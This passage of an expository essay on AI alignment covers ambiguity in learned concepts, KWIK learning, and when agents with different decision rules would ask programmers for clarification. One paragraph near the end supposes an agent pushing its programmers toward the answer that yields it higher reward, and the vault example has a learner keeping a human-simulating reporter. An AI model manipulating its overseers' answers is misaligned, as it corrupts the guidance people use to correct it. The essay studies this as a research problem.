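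Models that differ only in their random seeds are especially likely to share mistakes. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained such models on medical images and predicted only when every member of an ensemble agreed. This generally improved accuracy, but on chest X-rays the members still agreed on some wrong diagnoses. *Agreement versus Softmax under Spatial Disambiguation* (2026) compares ten saved versions of one model on queries where several objects could fit the description. All ten agreed on 18.4% of the queries and were wrong on 35.3% of those. Selecting the same number of queries by the final version's own confidence gave a lower error rate, 29.4%.

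Comparing error rates only on answered cases can mislead. *When AI Should Not Decide* (2026) tested methods for automated job interviews. The method with the least disagreement (1.95%) kept 71% of responses, while one that kept 93% had more (4.5%). The paper warns that the stricter method may have dropped the hard cases. *CHASE* (2026) uses a score that counts abstaining as correct on ambiguous cases and as a mistake on clear ones. This requires knowing which cases are ambiguous, as the designers of a simulated test do.

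Someone still has to decide the cases a system declines. If the RisCanvi system declined whenever its 78 models disagreed, prison staff would have to judge about 30% of prisoners without it. Singh and Castillo cite evidence that both experts and laypeople overestimate the risk of reoffending, so abstaining could work against those prisoners. Their alternative is to give each prisoner the lowest score from any model, which they describe as a built-in appeal.

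### Noticing that the examples fit two ideas

An agent can ask a question that separates the readings instead of handing over the whole decision, but first it has to notice that there is more than one reading. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues call this problem inductive ambiguity identification in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They retell a story, possibly a fable, about an army network trained to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. All the photographs of Soviet tanks were taken on a sunny day and all those of American tanks on a cloudy day, so the network learned to detect brightness. They want a system that would notice that it had never seen a Soviet tank on a cloudy day and ask about one.

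Active learning is the study of programs that choose which examples people should label. Such a program might keep every hypothesis that fits the data so far and look for an example that those hypotheses would label differently. Here, one labeled photograph of an American tank in sunshine would rule out the brightness hypothesis.

A program whose only hypothesis is brightness will ask useless questions. In an example from Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions*, such a program shows the user random fields of pixels at medium brightness to find out exactly how bright a "tank" must be. The puzzled user labels them all "not a tank", and the program infers that only very bright pictures count. Arbital suggests blocking the learned concept and checking whether the program can learn a different one from the same examples. Another suggestion is to generate new pictures from the learned concept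 and test whether a second program can tell them from the real examples. Random bright pictures would fail this test because they contain no tanks.

### Learners that know what they know

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, describe a kind of learning, KWIK for short, that limits the number of questions. In the simplest version, the learner has a finite list of hypotheses, one of which is true. An opponent can choose the cases it faces. For each case, the learner must either answer correctly or say "I don't know", and then it sees the right answer. It works as follows:

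1. Find what each remaining hypothesis predicts for the new case.
2. If they all predict the same thing, give that answer.
3. If they differ, say "I don't know" and get the right answer.
4. Delete every hypothesis that predicted something else.

The answer to each question rules out at least one hypothesis, and a learner with one hypothesis left never needs to ask. A learner that starts with N hypotheses therefore asks at most N − 1 questions, regardless of the order of the cases.

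Li and colleagues give the example of a bar owner who wants to predict fights. One regular starts a fight on every visit unless another regular, the peacemaker, is there too. With three regulars, there are six hypotheses about who has which role. If regulars 1 and 2 come in without regular 3, there will be a fight only if regular 3 is the peacemaker, so the owner says "I don't know." A fight breaks out, which leaves two hypotheses. The owner can now predict that no group including regular 3 will fight, without knowing whether 1 or 2 is the troublemaker. The owner needs to know which one it is only when one of them comes in alone, and can then say "I don't know" a second time and find out from what happens.

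With ten regulars there are 90 hypotheses, so the owner says "I don't know" at most 89 times. An owner who memorised the outcome for each group might have to say it 1,024 times.

Many of these questions are needed only because the owner is never allowed a mistake. Suppose the owner may be wrong once, and follows the majority of the remaining hypotheses unless at least ten predict otherwise, in which case the owner says "I don't know". Each "I don't know" before the mistake then rules out at least ten hypotheses. If the majority turns out to be wrong, at most nine hypotheses remain, and eight more questions are enough. Starting from 90 hypotheses, the owner never needs more than 15 questions. Allowing one mistake is reasonable for a bar owner, but not for an agent whose first mistake could be a disaster.

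For some kinds of hypotheses, a learner can avoid every mistake only by asking an impractical number of questions. Suppose the answer is "yes" only when certain features, out of n possible ones, are all present. Li and colleagues note that a learner that guesses "no" when unsure makes at most n + 1 mistakes, while one that may never be wrong might need on the order of 2^(n/2) questions. With 40 features, that is at most 41 mistakes or about a million questions. The learner also has to keep track of every remaining hypothesis, which can take an exponential amount of memory, according to *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015).

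The guarantee also requires the true hypothesis to be on the list. If every hypothesis about the tanks were a rule about brightness, they could all misclassify a Soviet tank on a dark day, and the learner would not ask about it. *Agnostic KWIK Learning and Efficient Approximate Reinforcement Learning* allows for hypotheses that are only approximately right. Taylor and colleagues point out that the number of questions can then grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, even for linear hypotheses.

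An implausible hypothesis does less damage here than under maximin. Adding the far-fetched reading r3 changed the maximin agent's action, but adding one hypothesis to a KWIK learner's list raises the limit on its questions by only one.

### What an answer is worth

When an agent finds several things that "diamond" could mean, Arbital recommends asking the programmers instead of optimising a probabilistic mix of the candidates. But an agent's decision rule may give it no reason to ask. Suppose the agent in the payoff table can learn by asking which reading of h is right, but not whether h or k is true. If the answer is r1, the best action is B, worth 8.8. If it is r2, the best action is C, worth 4.2.

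| Rule | Choice without asking | Choice if told r1 | Choice if told r2 | Most it would pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection | A | A | A | 0 |
| Averaging, equal weights | B | B | C | 1.7 |
| Maximin inside h | C | B | C | 0 |
| Minimax regret | B | B | C | 3.4 |

The rejecting agent has discarded h, so it has no reason to ask which reading is meant. The averaging agent expects 0.5 × 8.8 + 0.5 × 4.2 = 6.5 if it asks and 4.8 if it doesn't, a difference of 1.7. The regret-minimising agent risks a regret of 3.4 if it chooses B without asking. If it asks, its only regret is the fee, so it would accept any fee up to 3.4.

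The maximin agent can guarantee 4.2 by choosing C. If it asks, the answer might be r2, and it would still get only 4.2, so any fee would lower its guarantee. It is indifferent even to a free answer, although learning that r1 is right would gain it 4.6. If the safe option C were removed, leaving only A and B, the agent could guarantee 2.0 without asking and 3.6 by asking, so it would pay up to 1.6 to ask. A designer who wants a maximin agent to ask more often could make questions free and have it break ties in favour of asking.

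The averaging agent's willingness to ask depends on w, its weight on r1. An answer is worth 4.6w when w is below 0.425 and 3.4(1 − w) when w is above it. This value peaks at about 1.96, where the agent is undecided between B and C, and is only about 0.05 at w = 0.01. So if a designer mistakenly gives the true reading a very low weight, the agent also has little reason to ask which reading is meant.

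If P(h) were below 0.375, A would be the best action under both readings. No answer could then change what any of these agents did, so none of them would give up any reward to get one. A KWIK learner would ask whenever its hypotheses made different predictions, even if the same action was best under all of them.

Waiting for the answer may also reduce the payoffs. If it reduces every payoff by the same percentage, the averaging agent should ask only if the reduction is below about 26%, and the regret-minimising agent only if it is below about 39%. The maximin agent should not wait at all.

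### When people give bad answers or none

KWIK learning assumes that the answers are right. In the vault example, the direct translator and the human simulator give different answers only when a thief has faked the footage. A learner that kept both as hypotheses would notice the conflict and ask someone whether the diamond is still there. That person sees the faked footage and, without the information that only the machine has, says yes. The learner then deletes the direct translator and permanently keeps the human simulator, so asking has made it worse.

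The programmers may also have no answer. If they have never considered whether carbon-14 diamonds count, they will have to decide when the agent asks, and their replies might vary with the wording of the question or the day. The agent could ask many people and estimate how often they say yes. Using a formula that Li and colleagues give for learning the bias of a coin, it could estimate this to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence from 185 independent replies. But if 60% say yes, the agent still has to decide how to use that figure, and using it as a weight would mean averaging the readings again.

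An agent might also try to influence the programmers' answer. In the payoff table, the agent can expect 8.8 if told r1 but only 4.2 if told r2, so it has a reason to push them towards r1 if it treats their reply as making a reading correct. If it instead treats the reply as evidence about something already settled, it learns nothing from a reply it has forced. Arbital lists as a research goal an analysis showing that an agent would treat what its goal refers to as a historical fact that its later actions could not change.

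Finally, the agent has to know whom to ask. Arbital describes an agent that learned to think of its programmers as made of carbon atoms and then finds only quantum fields in its model of the world. The designers could define the programmers as whoever appears on a particular webcam, but then the agent couldn't recognise them through a new camera. A more general definition would have to pick them out inside the agent's model, which is the same problem as finding the diamonds.

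A commenter on *Identifying ambiguous inductions* thought that a moderately sophisticated reasoner could predict what a person would say about two conflicting classifications, so the hard part was getting it to care about the person's preferences. Another replied that if the agent has to learn by induction what a user is and what a user wants, it can't rely on knowing this whenever it meets an ambiguity. The first commenter agreed, and suggested using easier inferences to guide harder ones. The designers would then have to decide how far to trust the earliest inferences, which the agent makes before it knows whom to ask.
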